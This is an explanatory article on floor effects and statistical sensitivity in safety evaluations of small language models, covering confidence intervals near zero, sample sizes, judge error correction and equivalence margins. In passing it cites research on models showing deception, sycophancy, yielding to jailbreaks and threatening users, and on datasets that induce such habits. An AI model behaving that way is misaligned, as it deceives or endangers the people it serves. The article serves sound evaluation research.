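# Floor effects and measurement sensitivity in safety evaluations of weak models

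## What a floor effect is and why weak models run into it

A floor effect occurs when many of the people or systems taking a test score at or near the lowest value it can register, so their scores no longer reflect the differences between them. The same problem at the top of the scale is called a ceiling effect. Psychologists have long dealt with both, and both also occur in safety evaluations of AI language models, where researchers try to measure how often a model does something harmful and whether a change to the model makes the harm rarer.

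The usual illustration is an adult IQ test given to preschool children. A bright four-year-old and a struggling one both miss nearly every question and score near the minimum. If they took the test again after a year of extra lessons, their scores might barely change, however much they had learned.

Clinical intelligence tests have a similar problem, as most do not measure IQ below 40. *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* (Sansone, Schneider and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier work with 217 children who had fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability. On the arithmetic part of a standard test, 94% of the boys got the lowest possible score. The raw answers still contained some of the lost information. In one worked example, a ten-year-old gets a raw score of 10 on a subtest where children of that age average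 24.31, with a standard deviation of 3.37, so the child is 4.25 standard deviations below the average. The published conversion table stops at three standard deviations below and gives a score of 1. Sansone and colleagues computed the score directly from the raw result, on the same scale, and got −2.75.

The share of test-takers who must score at the bottom for a test to have a floor effect is set by convention. *Modeling Floor Effects in Standardized Vocabulary Test Scores*, a study of preschool children, notes that no definition is universally accepted. One rule of thumb, which *Assessment of Sensory Processing and Executive Functions in Childhood* applies to a questionnaire, is that a floor effect exists when more than 15% of respondents get the lowest possible score.

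### Items, responses, a judge and a rate

A safety evaluation starts with a list of items, typically requests that a model ought to decline, such as a request for help with a crime. The model responds to each item, a judge labels each response safe or unsafe, and the share of responses with a given label is the rate. Terms vary a little between groups. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government-backed AI evaluators, uses "test item" for a single question, "trial" for a single attempt at it, and "LLM-as-a-judge" for the now common practice of using a language model to grade responses.

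The unsafe rate is the share of responses that the judge labels unsafe, and the safe rate is the share it labels safe. If those are the only two labels, the rates add up to 100%, so an unsafe rate of 1% and a safe rate of 99% are the same result. Whether that result is at a floor or a ceiling depends only on which rate is reported, so "the model scored low" is ambiguous unless the rate is named.

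An intervention is any deliberate change whose effect on safety is being tested, such as a training method or a new set of standing instructions. The baseline rate is the rate before the intervention, or in a comparison model that did not receive it.

A weak model is one with low general capability. It follows instructions poorly, drifts off topic, or writes barely coherent text. A capable model that behaves badly is less safe, but it isn't weak. Most safety benchmarks (fixed sets of items that many groups share) come from work on larger, more fluent models, so giving one to a weak model is roughly like giving an adult IQ test to a four-year-old.

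Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 26 small models on five such benchmarks. The models had between 124 million and 4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled each response as harmful, safe, or in between, with the middle label for responses that neither comply nor openly refuse. Six of the 26 models had the same unsafe rate, 1%, but their safe rates, here the share of explicit refusals, ranged from 13% for GPT-2 Small (2019) to 73% for Gemma 2-2B (2024).

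The gap comes from the middle label, which went to 86% of GPT-2 Small's responses and 26% of Gemma's. A judge with only two labels would have to classify those responses as safe or unsafe. If it counted them as safe, the two models would tie at 99%. If it counted the same responses as unsafe, GPT-2 Small would score 13% and Gemma 73%, a difference of 60 percentage points.

GPT-2 Small, a weak model, gives about four unsafe responses out of 400. An intervention could lower its unsafe rate by at most about one percentage point, but could raise it by as much as 99. The low rate may not reflect safety, because a benchmark made up only of harmful requests can't distinguish a decision to refuse from a failure to understand the task. *Lumen-bench* (2026) makes this point about models that operate software tools.

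Weak models can also show the opposite pattern, where a model rarely responds safely. In the same study, TinyLlama 1.1B Chat gave harmful responses 73% of the time and safe ones 11% of the time on AirBench, a set of 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. This is presumably because its training taught it to answer requests but little about when to decline them. Here the safe rate is near its floor. An intervention that eliminated all of TinyLlama's safe behaviour would lower that rate by only 11 percentage points, compared with 90 for a model that started at 90%.

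Some models are near both floors at once. On HarmBench, 3% of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B's responses were rated harmful and 5% safe, and the other 92% fell in between.

### Why anyone tests weak models

One reason to still include weak models in safety research is that people use them. Small models run on local devices and in other settings that require low cost, low delay and privacy, and Shaik and colleagues note that companies increasingly build them into commercial products.

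The other reason is that small models are cheap test beds for methods that researchers would eventually like to use on large ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods, each meant to reduce one of ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The agents tested their methods on open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, so they could try 1,601 methods, a search that would be too expensive on a frontier model. By Anthropic's account, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. For each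 behaviour, the researchers then applied a leading method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held up there too.

Chen and colleagues had to avoid floor effects to do this. They scored every benchmark so that higher is safer, with 1 as a perfect score, and they accepted a pairing of model and behaviour only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety benchmark for that behaviour. A model above 0.9 has too little room to improve. Below 0.05, they reasoned, the model may lack some ability the benchmark requires, and a method for changing its behaviour would have nothing to work with. They also required at least 25 independently graded samples per benchmark. No model had to qualify for every behaviour, and they used five models to cover the ten behaviours.

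Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, measured four small models on 1,840 harmful prompts before doing any training of their own, and found unsafe rates of 5.1%, 6.8%, 9.4% and 27.0%. If the upper limit of 0.9 were applied to the safe rate, only the model at 27.0% would qualify.

Screening of this kind is good practice. NAAIMES likewise warns that benchmarks that are too easy or too hard are no use for comparing models. But only researchers who are free to choose their models can screen this way. Someone who has to know whether a particular small model is safe to release must work with whatever baseline rate that model has.

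### Four kinds of floor

So far, the floor has mostly been a rate of zero, but it also takes other forms that are easier to overlook.

- A hard zero: a count of unsafe responses cannot fall below none, so a model with four unsafe responses out of 400 has one percentage point left to lose.
- The chance level: on a multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right by guessing, about 25% of them on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question.
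- The judge's false alarms: a judge that mistakes harmless responses for unsafe ones keeps the measured unsafe rate above zero even for a model that does no harm, as when Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a widely used safety classifier, Llama Guard, flagging many meaningless one-character responses as unsafe.
- A floor below zero: a score that measures change from a starting point turns negative when a model gets worse, and its lowest value depends on where the model began. The "closed fraction" of Chen and colleagues, which is (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), can drop to −1 for a model that starts at 0.5 but only to about −0.05 for one that starts at 0.05.

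A model can score below the chance level. On BBQ, a test of social bias with three options, guessing should give about 33%, yet DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B scored close to zero because it kept writing words such as "Okay" instead of a letter. A score below chance usually indicates a problem other than a lack of knowledge, in this case the format of the answers.

### Points, odds and log-odds

Percentage points are the natural way to report a change in a rate, and for many purposes the best one. Near a floor they run out, though, and so researchers often turn to odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1−p) for a rate p. At a rate of 20% the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, one unsafe response for every four safe ones. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, ln(p/(1−p)). They have no upper or lower limit: as a rate creeps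 towards zero, its log-odds fall without end. (A rate of exactly zero has no finite log-odds at all, which is a nuisance in practice.)

The odds ratio measures an intervention's effect on this scale. It is the odds after the intervention divided by the odds before, so 1 means no change and 2 means the odds doubled.

| Rate | Odds | Log-odds | Rate after the odds double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | −4.60 | 2.0% |
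| 5% | 0.053 | −2.94 | 9.5% |
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 | 33.3% |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 66.7% |

Every row of the table has an odds ratio of 2, but the change in percentage points grows from about 1 at the top to almost 17 at the bottom. The two scales can also rank changes differently. Going from 1% to 5% is a change of 4 points with an odds ratio of 5.2, while going from 20% to 50% is a change of 30 points with an odds ratio of 4. Which effect counts as bigger depends on what the number is used for.

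The size of a difference in log-odds doesn't depend on whether a report gives the safe rate or the unsafe rate. A 99% safe rate has log-odds of +4.60 and a 1% unsafe rate has log-odds of −4.60, so switching rates only inverts the odds ratio. A difference in percentage points also keeps its size and changes only its sign. Relative changes do depend on which rate the report gives. If the unsafe rate rises from 1% to 2%, unsafe responses double, while safe responses fall by about a hundredth.

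Suppose a model gives four unsafe responses to 400 requests, and nine after an intervention. The unsafe rate has risen by 1.25 points, and the odds ratio is about 2.3. The first question is whether the intervention caused the increase, or whether the unchanged model could just as easily have given nine unsafe responses on another run or with another 400 requests.

Suppose researchers test a dozen interventions on the same model, and the harmful ones show clear effects while the helpful ones barely register. The model may be easier to damage than to improve, or the difference may come from the scale. If the baseline score is 1 on a scale from 0 to 100, a helpful intervention can lower it by at most one point, while a harmful one can raise it by up to 99.

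## What a handful of unsafe responses can show

Suppose a model gives no unsafe responses to 400 requests. Its measured unsafe rate is 0%, but its true rate across all similar requests may be higher. A model that responds unsafely to an average of one request in a thousand would still give no unsafe responses to 400 requests about two times in three.

If the true rate is p and the responses are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no unsafe response in n is (1−p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows. By the usual convention, the highest rate still compatible with a clean result is the one at which the chance has dropped to 5%:

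(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1−p) is very close to −p, which leaves p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 400 requests it gives an upper bound of 0.75%. (The bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% on each side, and its upper end is nearer 3.7/n.)

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. A result with no unsafe responses puts the true unsafe rate below 0.57%. This is good evidence against a rate of 1%, since a model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time, but poor evidence against a rate of 0.1%, since such a model would pass 59.4% of the time. Reducing that 59.4% to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. For much rarer harms, researchers have to extrapolate from measures finer than a count of unsafe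 responses.

Many tests are smaller than AdvBench. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that commonly used jailbreaking datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often run only a subset, in one case 40 prompts. A model that gives no unsafe responses to 40 prompts could still have a true unsafe response rate of 7%.

A single unsafe response can be evidence for either a higher or a lower unsafe rate. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model tested on 520 prompts, one with twice the unsafe rate of the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a test with no unsafe responses is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. One unsafe response also favors the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a 1% rate would produce about five on average. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a test with no unsafe responses favors the lower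 rate by only 1.3 to 1, and one unsafe response favors the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1, so either result does little to distinguish these two rates.

### Intervals that work near zero

Once a test finds some unsafe responses, it also matters how low the true rate could be. Researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval, which is a range produced by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured rate p, where the standard error for n responses is √(p(1−p)/n). This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve.

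The normal approximation is unreliable when the measured rate is near zero. It estimates the noise from the measured rate, so if none of 400 responses is unsafe, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 400 requests can't establish that the true rate is exactly zero. It also uses a symmetric bell curve, although counts can't fall below zero. With one, two or three unsafe responses out of 400, the lower end of the interval is therefore a negative rate.

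Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests whose true rates they knew. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and coverage is far lower when the true rate is near 0. At a true unsafe rate of 1%, a test of 100 requests produces no unsafe responses 37% of the time, and the interval then has zero width and excludes the true rate.

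There are three common replacements:

- The Wilson interval also uses a bell curve, but for each candidate rate it calculates the noise that this candidate would produce. The noise is therefore never zero just because the count was.
- The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the rate at which a count this low, or lower, would have a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the mirror image.
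- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, here one that treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k unsafe responses out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(1+k, 1+n−k), and the interval is its middle 95%.

For 400 independent responses they give:

| Unsafe responses | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.95% | 0% to 0.92% | 0.01% to 0.92% |
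| 4 | 0.02% to 1.98% | 0.39% to 2.54% | 0.27% to 2.54% | 0.41% to 2.53% |
| 9 | 0.80% to 3.70% | 1.19% to 4.22% | 1.03% to 4.23% | 1.20% to 4.22% |

The replacement intervals agree closely, and all have higher upper limits than the textbook interval. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. But Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least the stated coverage, which may justify some extra width when the purpose is to put an upper limit on harm.

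### How many responses a comparison needs

The intervals for four and nine unsafe responses overlap a good deal, but overlap alone doesn't show that the two rates could be equal. Fisher's exact test checks this more directly. Given a total of 13 unsafe responses, chance alone would split them between two groups of 400 at least as unevenly as 4 and 9 26% of the time, so an intervention followed by such a rise may well have had no effect.

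A researcher can work out in advance how many responses would be enough. Two conventions go into the calculation. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of finding a difference of a given size when it does exist. For two independent groups, or arms, with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of responses per arm is approximately:

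n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the first number coming from the significance level and the second from the power.

If a model has an unsafe rate of 2%, detecting an intervention that halves the rate to 1% takes about 2,300 responses per arm, while detecting one that doubles it to 4% takes about 1,140. The doubling takes fewer responses, even though its data are noisier, because it changes the rate by two percentage points instead of one, and the required sample size shrinks with the square of that change.

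A study with 1,140 responses per arm would therefore have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling but only about a 50% chance of detecting the halving. Its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true change it would have an 80% chance of detecting, is a rise of two points or a fall of about 1.3 points, and a fall of that size from 2% eliminates about two-thirds of the unsafe responses. If half of a set of interventions doubled the rate and the other half halved it, researchers who tested them all this way would report more harmful interventions than helpful ones.

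This asymmetry comes from comparing equal ratios. It reverses for equal changes in percentage points, since detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 responses per arm, more than detecting a fall from 2% to 1%.

From a lower baseline, even a perfect intervention can be hard to confirm. If a model gives four unsafe responses out of 400 and an intervention removes all of them, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.12, meaning that a result at least this extreme would have a 12% chance of occurring if the intervention did nothing. An increase would be significant at the 5% level once the count reached 13. Fisher's test is conservative with small counts, and some other tests give a p-value close to 0.05 for the same drop from four to zero, but the count cannot fall below zero. Kaur estimates that the 400-request HarmBench has 18.7% power to detect a halving from 1% to 0.5%. Reaching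 80% power would take 4,670 prompts per arm.

*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four language models give better answers when told about the user's current state, such as how focused or tired the user is. The researchers work for Area 2 AI, the company that developed this way of describing users. Human raters checked responses for safety. When the models received the description along with rules for adapting to it, 6 of 72 cases failed, compared with 1 of 72 when they received neither. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +15.7 and a p-value of 0.116, or 0.579 after correction for the number of safety comparisons.

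Arroyo Gallego and colleagues rightly treat this as a reason for further study and claim neither harm nor safety. Eight failures against one would have been significant before the correction. The study could not have detected a benefit from the added information, which could have prevented at most one failure. Differences between models are also hard to establish. GPT-5.6 Terra had no failures in 90 cases, but the upper end of its interval is 4.02%, above the 3.33% failure rate measured for Claude Sonnet 5.

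The study calls these cases "safety-floor failures". Its safety floor is a minimum standard that a response must meet. For example, a response to a user who describes signs of a stroke fails if it suggests waiting until tomorrow. The term is unrelated to floor effects, although a baseline of 1 in 72 is close to a floor effect.

### Repeated samples of one prompt

Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can get a safe response one time and an unsafe one the next. Researchers therefore often sample several responses to each prompt. This makes the sample look large, but the formulas above assume independent responses, and responses to the same prompt tend to be similar.

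Suppose the 400 responses came from 80 requests with five samples each. If the model treats a given request the same way every time, the extra four samples add nothing. A clean result is then really 0 out of 80, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.75% instead of 0.75%. If the five samples were no more alike than responses to different requests, 0.75% would be right. Real cases fall somewhere in between, and the design effect describes where:

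design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, and 400 responses carry about as much information as 133 independent ones. Different prompts can also be alike, because test builders often write many variations on one template. In Kaur's example, a set with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of just 0.1 has an effective sample size that is 29% of the nominal one.

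According to Kaur, Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, with five samples each, and found four prompts with at least one response worse than a fixed refusal. That gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But users see individual responses, and Anthropic's report doesn't include the number of bad responses among the 1,640 sampled. About half of the samples for one of the four prompts were bad.

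With no unsafe responses, the data contain no information about how strongly unsafe responses cluster, so ρ has to come from another source. The standard error often used for clustered data is also zero. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters kept the right coverage at every sample size. More samples per prompt still help researchers estimate how the tested model behaves on those prompts, but they need more prompts to learn how it behaves on others.

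In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) allowed for clustering when they measured a base rate. They searched for training datasets that look ordinary but give a model an unrelated habit, such as threatening the user. To tell whether a dataset had this effect, they needed to know how often the model already behaved that way. For each behaviour, they sampled four responses from the untuned model to each of 75 to 96 prompts, and a judge scored each response 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour. The average score is the base rate.

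They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates repeated tests by resampling the existing data. In each of 2,000 rounds, they randomly resampled the prompts and then the four responses within each chosen prompt. They call the upper end of the resulting 95% interval the "elicitation floor", meaning a threshold rather than the bottom of a scale. A dataset counted as producing the behaviour only if the model trained on it scored above this threshold.

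Ye and colleagues' main test model, the 1.7-billion-parameter qwen3-1.7b, scored 0.102 on encouraging drunk driving and below 0.06 on the other seven behaviours. On two of those, threatening the user and speaking as if from the nineteenth century, it scored exactly zero. Redrawing from a list of zeros gives only zeros, so the elicitation floor was also zero, and a single borderline response would have been enough to exceed it. They therefore also required at least three responses to score above zero. This rule removed 27% to 28% of the candidate datasets for these two behaviours and at most 1% for any other.

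A rough calculation shows why the rule was needed. The untuned model answered each of the 96 prompts about threats four times, giving 384 responses. If 0.5% of its responses tended to show some sign of threatening the user, and the responses were independent, it would have scored zero in about 15% of such tests. Each trained model answered the 96 prompts once. At the same rate, a model that training had not changed would show at least one such response 38% of the time, but three or more only about 1% of the time. For a later release, Ye and colleagues made the standard stricter again, because training on ordinary data was enough to exceed the elicitation floor for some behaviours.

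### When the judge makes mistakes

These calculations all assume that the judge's labels are correct. A judge can miss unsafe responses or flag safe ones. Near the floor, false flags matter more because almost all the responses are safe.

Two numbers describe a judge. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe responses it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe responses it leaves alone. For a true unsafe rate p, the rate it reports is on average:

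reported rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

A judge might catch 90% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones. If the true unsafe rate is 1%, the judge flags about 2.9% of responses, with 0.9% from real cases and 1.98% from false alarms. More than two-thirds of its flags are mistakes. If an intervention halves the true rate to 0.5%, the flagged rate drops only to about 2.4%. False alarms create a floor at 2%, which is the rate the judge would flag for a model that is never unsafe.

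They also add noise. With a perfect judge, detecting this halving takes the 4,670 responses per arm that Kaur calculated, but with this judge it takes about 21,000.

If the judge's error rates are known, a researcher can solve the equation for p:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a reported rate of 2.88%, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 1%, the true rate. The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language-model judges. It removes the bias but doesn't make a difference between two arms easier to detect, because it divides both the difference and its uncertainty by 0.88. The study therefore still needs 21,000 responses per arm.

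*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is close to zero. Such a judge flags safe and unsafe responses almost equally often, and dividing by a number near zero magnifies every error. Near the floor, even a good judge can produce a negative corrected rate. If the judge with a 2% false positive rate flags 1.5% of responses in a test, the corrected rate is −0.6%, which researchers then have to round up to zero.

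Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, usually from a set of responses that people have labeled by hand. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as:

[ r(1−r)/n + (1−p)² × Sp(1−Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1−Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

In this formula, r is the reported rate, Se is the sensitivity, Sp is the specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of hand-labeled safe and unsafe responses. When p is small, the last term nearly vanishes, while the middle term stays almost the same size. Most of the labeling effort should then go into safe responses, to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. With 100 labeled safe responses, the middle term alone gives the example judge's corrected rate a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the 1% rate being measured. Reducing that to 0.25 points takes about 4,000 labeled safe responses.

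Actual calibration sets are often much smaller. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether items from two reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and the researchers checked its judgments on 164 pairs. It wrongly matched 3 of the 94 pairs that were not similar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2% with an exact confidence interval from about 0.7% to 9%. That would be precise enough for measuring a rate around 50%, but it would allow very little to be concluded about an unsafe rate of 1% or 2%.

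The correction can't turn a reported rate of zero into a positive number. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that recognized only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a company's AI agents and reported no failures in one batch. The true rate in such a case stays unknown until people check some of the responses themselves. If they check enough to estimate the judge's sensitivity, the rule of three still gives a weaker upper bound of 3/(n × sensitivity). For 400 responses and a sensitivity of 20%, the bound is 3.75%.

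It makes sense to report the corrected rate alongside the raw one, not in place of it. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, reports both for a judge that flags too much, and uses the corrected figures as a check on the main result.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the hand-labeled responses as on the test, and that the intervention doesn't change this rate. Both assumptions are doubtful for weak models, because judges can misclassify garbled text, as Llama Guard did with one-character responses. Suppose an intervention leaves the true unsafe rate at 1% but makes the model's writing less coherent, and the judge's false alarm rate rises from 2% to 3%. The reported unsafe rate then rises from 2.9% to 3.9%, and the intervention appears to have made the model less safe. To detect this, researchers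 need hand-labeled responses from the model both before and after the intervention.

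## When "no effect" and "an effect" are both mistakes

A rise from four unsafe responses in 400 to nine is not statistically significant, so a researcher might report that the intervention had no effect on safety. That sentence could stand for any of three claims:

- The test detected no effect. This is true, but a small test can miss even a large effect.
- Any effect is smaller than a stated size, such as two percentage points. Data can support this claim, but a non-significant result alone does not.
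- There is no effect at all. No amount of data can establish this, because a small enough effect is always compatible with the result.

Researchers often treat a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, almost all of which based the claim on a non-significant result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) warns against the same mistake in claims that shrinking a language model barely reduces its accuracy, since a small enough test can't detect any loss.

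### The equivalence test

An equivalence test checks whether an effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, and for four and nine unsafe responses out of 400 it works like this:

1. Choose the margin before seeing the data, here two percentage points in either direction.
2. Ask whether the true rise could be two points or more. The measured rise is 1.25 points with a standard error of 0.89, which puts it 0.84 standard errors below the margin. If the true rise were two points, a result this low would occur about 20% of the time.
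3. Ask whether the unsafe rate could really have fallen by two points or more. If it had, a measured rise this large would occur about 0.01% of the time.
4. Declare equivalence only if both probabilities are below 5%. The 20% is too high, so the test fails.

A 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates gives the same answer. The rates are equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The level is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5% in one tail.

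An ordinary significance test asks a separate question, whether the 95% interval excludes zero. Together the two tests have four possible outcomes. The table shows one example of each, in percentage points and with the textbook standard error for simplicity. (With single-digit counts, a real analysis should use a method that works near zero.)

| Responses per arm | Unsafe before and after | Change | 90% interval | 95% interval | Result with a 2-point margin |
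|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 and 9 | +1.25 | −0.22 to 2.72 | −0.50 to 3.00 | undetermined |
| 400 | 4 and 24 | +5.0 | 2.88 to 7.12 | 2.48 to 7.52 | different, not equivalent |
| 4,000 | 40 and 44 | +0.1 | −0.27 to 0.47 | −0.35 to 0.55 | equivalent, no difference detected |
| 4,000 | 40 and 100 | +1.5 | 1.02 to 1.98 | 0.93 to 2.07 | different and equivalent |

The whole interval for the rise from 4 to 24 lies above the two-point margin, which is a stronger result than "not equivalent". Isager and Fitzgerald recommend a three-sided test, which checks at once whether an effect is below, within or above the margin.

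### Why a fixed margin fails near the floor

In the last row of the table, the unsafe rate rises from 1% to 2.5%, two and a half times the original rate. The increase is statistically significant, yet the equivalence test still classes the two rates as equivalent. The arithmetic is correct, but a margin of two percentage points is too wide for a baseline rate of 1%.

The margin is even less useful for detecting improvement. At this baseline, an intervention that eliminated every unsafe response would also count as equivalent to no intervention.

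*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) uses a two-point margin, acknowledges that two points mean something different at a baseline of 98% than at 70%, and gives results for each benchmark separately. The problem also occurs at the top of a scale. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested whether eight models at a ceiling were equivalent, with a margin of five points. The researchers chose five because the next group of models was 30 to 48 points away, which is sensible for deciding which group a model belongs to. But two scores within five points of the maximum can't differ by more than five, even if the models would look very different on a harder test.

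Drug trials had this problem long before AI evaluations did. *Ximelagatran vs warfarin for stroke prevention in patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation* compared a new blood thinner with the standard one in 3,922 patients. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests only whether the new treatment is worse by more than a set margin, in this case two percentage points a year. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the manufacturer had assumed that 3.1% of patients on the standard drug would have a stroke or similar event each year, so the new drug could pass with any rate under 5.1%, about 1.6 times as high.

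The trial recorded 88 events in 6,405 patient-years, or about 1.4% a year across both groups. Adding the two-point margin gives 3.4%, almost two and a half times as high. Public Citizen called the trial seriously flawed because of the margin, though it also considered the drug's other risks significant. The US Food and Drug Administration rejected the drug. *Trials and Tribulations of Noninferiority* (2006), a letter to a cardiology journal, objected that a similar critique had ignored a second trial and the pooled results.

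### Other margins and their costs

One alternative is a ratio margin, for example that the unsafe rate must neither double nor halve. At a baseline of 1%, this allows rates between 0.5% and 2%, so a rise to 2.5% would fail. However, testing against a ratio margin takes far more data. The table shows roughly how many responses per arm an equivalence test needs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the intervention has no effect.

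| Baseline unsafe rate | Two-point margin | Doubling-or-halving margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6,850 | 140 |
| 5% | 2,030 | 680 |
| 1% | 420 | 3,530 |

As the baseline falls, equivalence gets easier to show with a fixed margin, even though that margin allows a larger relative change. It gets harder with a ratio margin, and at a baseline of 0.1% the test needs about 35,600 responses per arm. A ratio margin is also too wide at high rates, where a rise from 20% to 39% would fall within it. If neither arm produces an unsafe response, the ratio is undefined.

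A margin can also be based on expected harm. Suppose a model will receive a million harmful requests a year, and its developer decides that up to 1,000 additional unsafe responses would be tolerable. The margin is then 0.1 percentage points, whatever the baseline. This is the most defensible choice in principle, because it is based on the consequences people care about. But it requires estimates of how often people will make such requests and how much damage each kind of response does, which a safety benchmark doesn't provide. A margin this small also requires a large sample. Even a one-sided test, which ignores improvements, needs about 122,000 responses per arm at a baseline of 1%.

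As a compromise, the medical statisticians Quartagno, Walker and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials* that researchers draw a curve in advance, called a "non-inferiority frontier", which sets the margin for each possible event rate in the control group. *The Smooth Away From Expected (SAFE) non-inferiority frontier* describes such a curve for a trial where the bad outcome was viral rebound. The margin is ten percentage points if the control group's rate is at least 9%, eight at 5%, and five at 1%. The researchers had considered a frontier that keeps statistical power stable, but it would have required a 32% larger sample. Their curve is still lenient at low event rates, since it allows a 1% rate to rise to six times its value, while a 9% rate can only roughly double.

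If nobody fixed a margin in advance, researchers can still report the narrowest one their data would support. For counts of four and nine unsafe responses, each out of 400, that margin is 2.7 percentage points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports such a margin for more than 11,000 paired trials, where even a trivial effect would be statistically significant. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls these figures exclusion bounds, because they rule out larger effects without showing that the remaining ones are negligible. When a bound is wider than any margin a researcher could defend, the result is inconclusive.

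### A safety finding that disappeared

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, on its own solutions to mathematics problems. In one version, called STaR, the model trained on solutions that reached the correct answer. In another, it generated several solutions to each problem and trained on those whose answer matched the majority.

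Earlier work had suggested that such training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Xu and colleagues first checked this with ten prompts, and the refusal rate was ten percentage points lower after STaR training. This drop was consistent with the earlier work, but a single request that the model used to refuse and now answered could explain all of it. The rate had also moved up and down during training instead of falling steadily.

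They then used 50 prompts about subjects such as fraud, violence and self-harm, with four responses to each. A response counted as a refusal if a typical refusal phrase appeared in its first 400 characters. They ran this test three times on the same stored models, so any difference between runs came from randomness in the responses. The refusal rate changed by −5, −1 and −0.5 points for STaR, and by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points for majority-vote training.

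The −11.5-point difference is statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −19.6 to −3.4. But a team would not have been justified in announcing that self-training damages safety after running only this test, or that it doesn't after running only the last one.

The design effect was 1.8 to 2.8, so the 200 responses carried perhaps as much information as 70 to 110 independent ones, and the minimum detectable effect was 9 to 12 points. Xu and colleagues therefore report only that any change is smaller than about 11 points, without claiming harm or safety. They add that a better test would need several times as many prompts, not just more responses per prompt.

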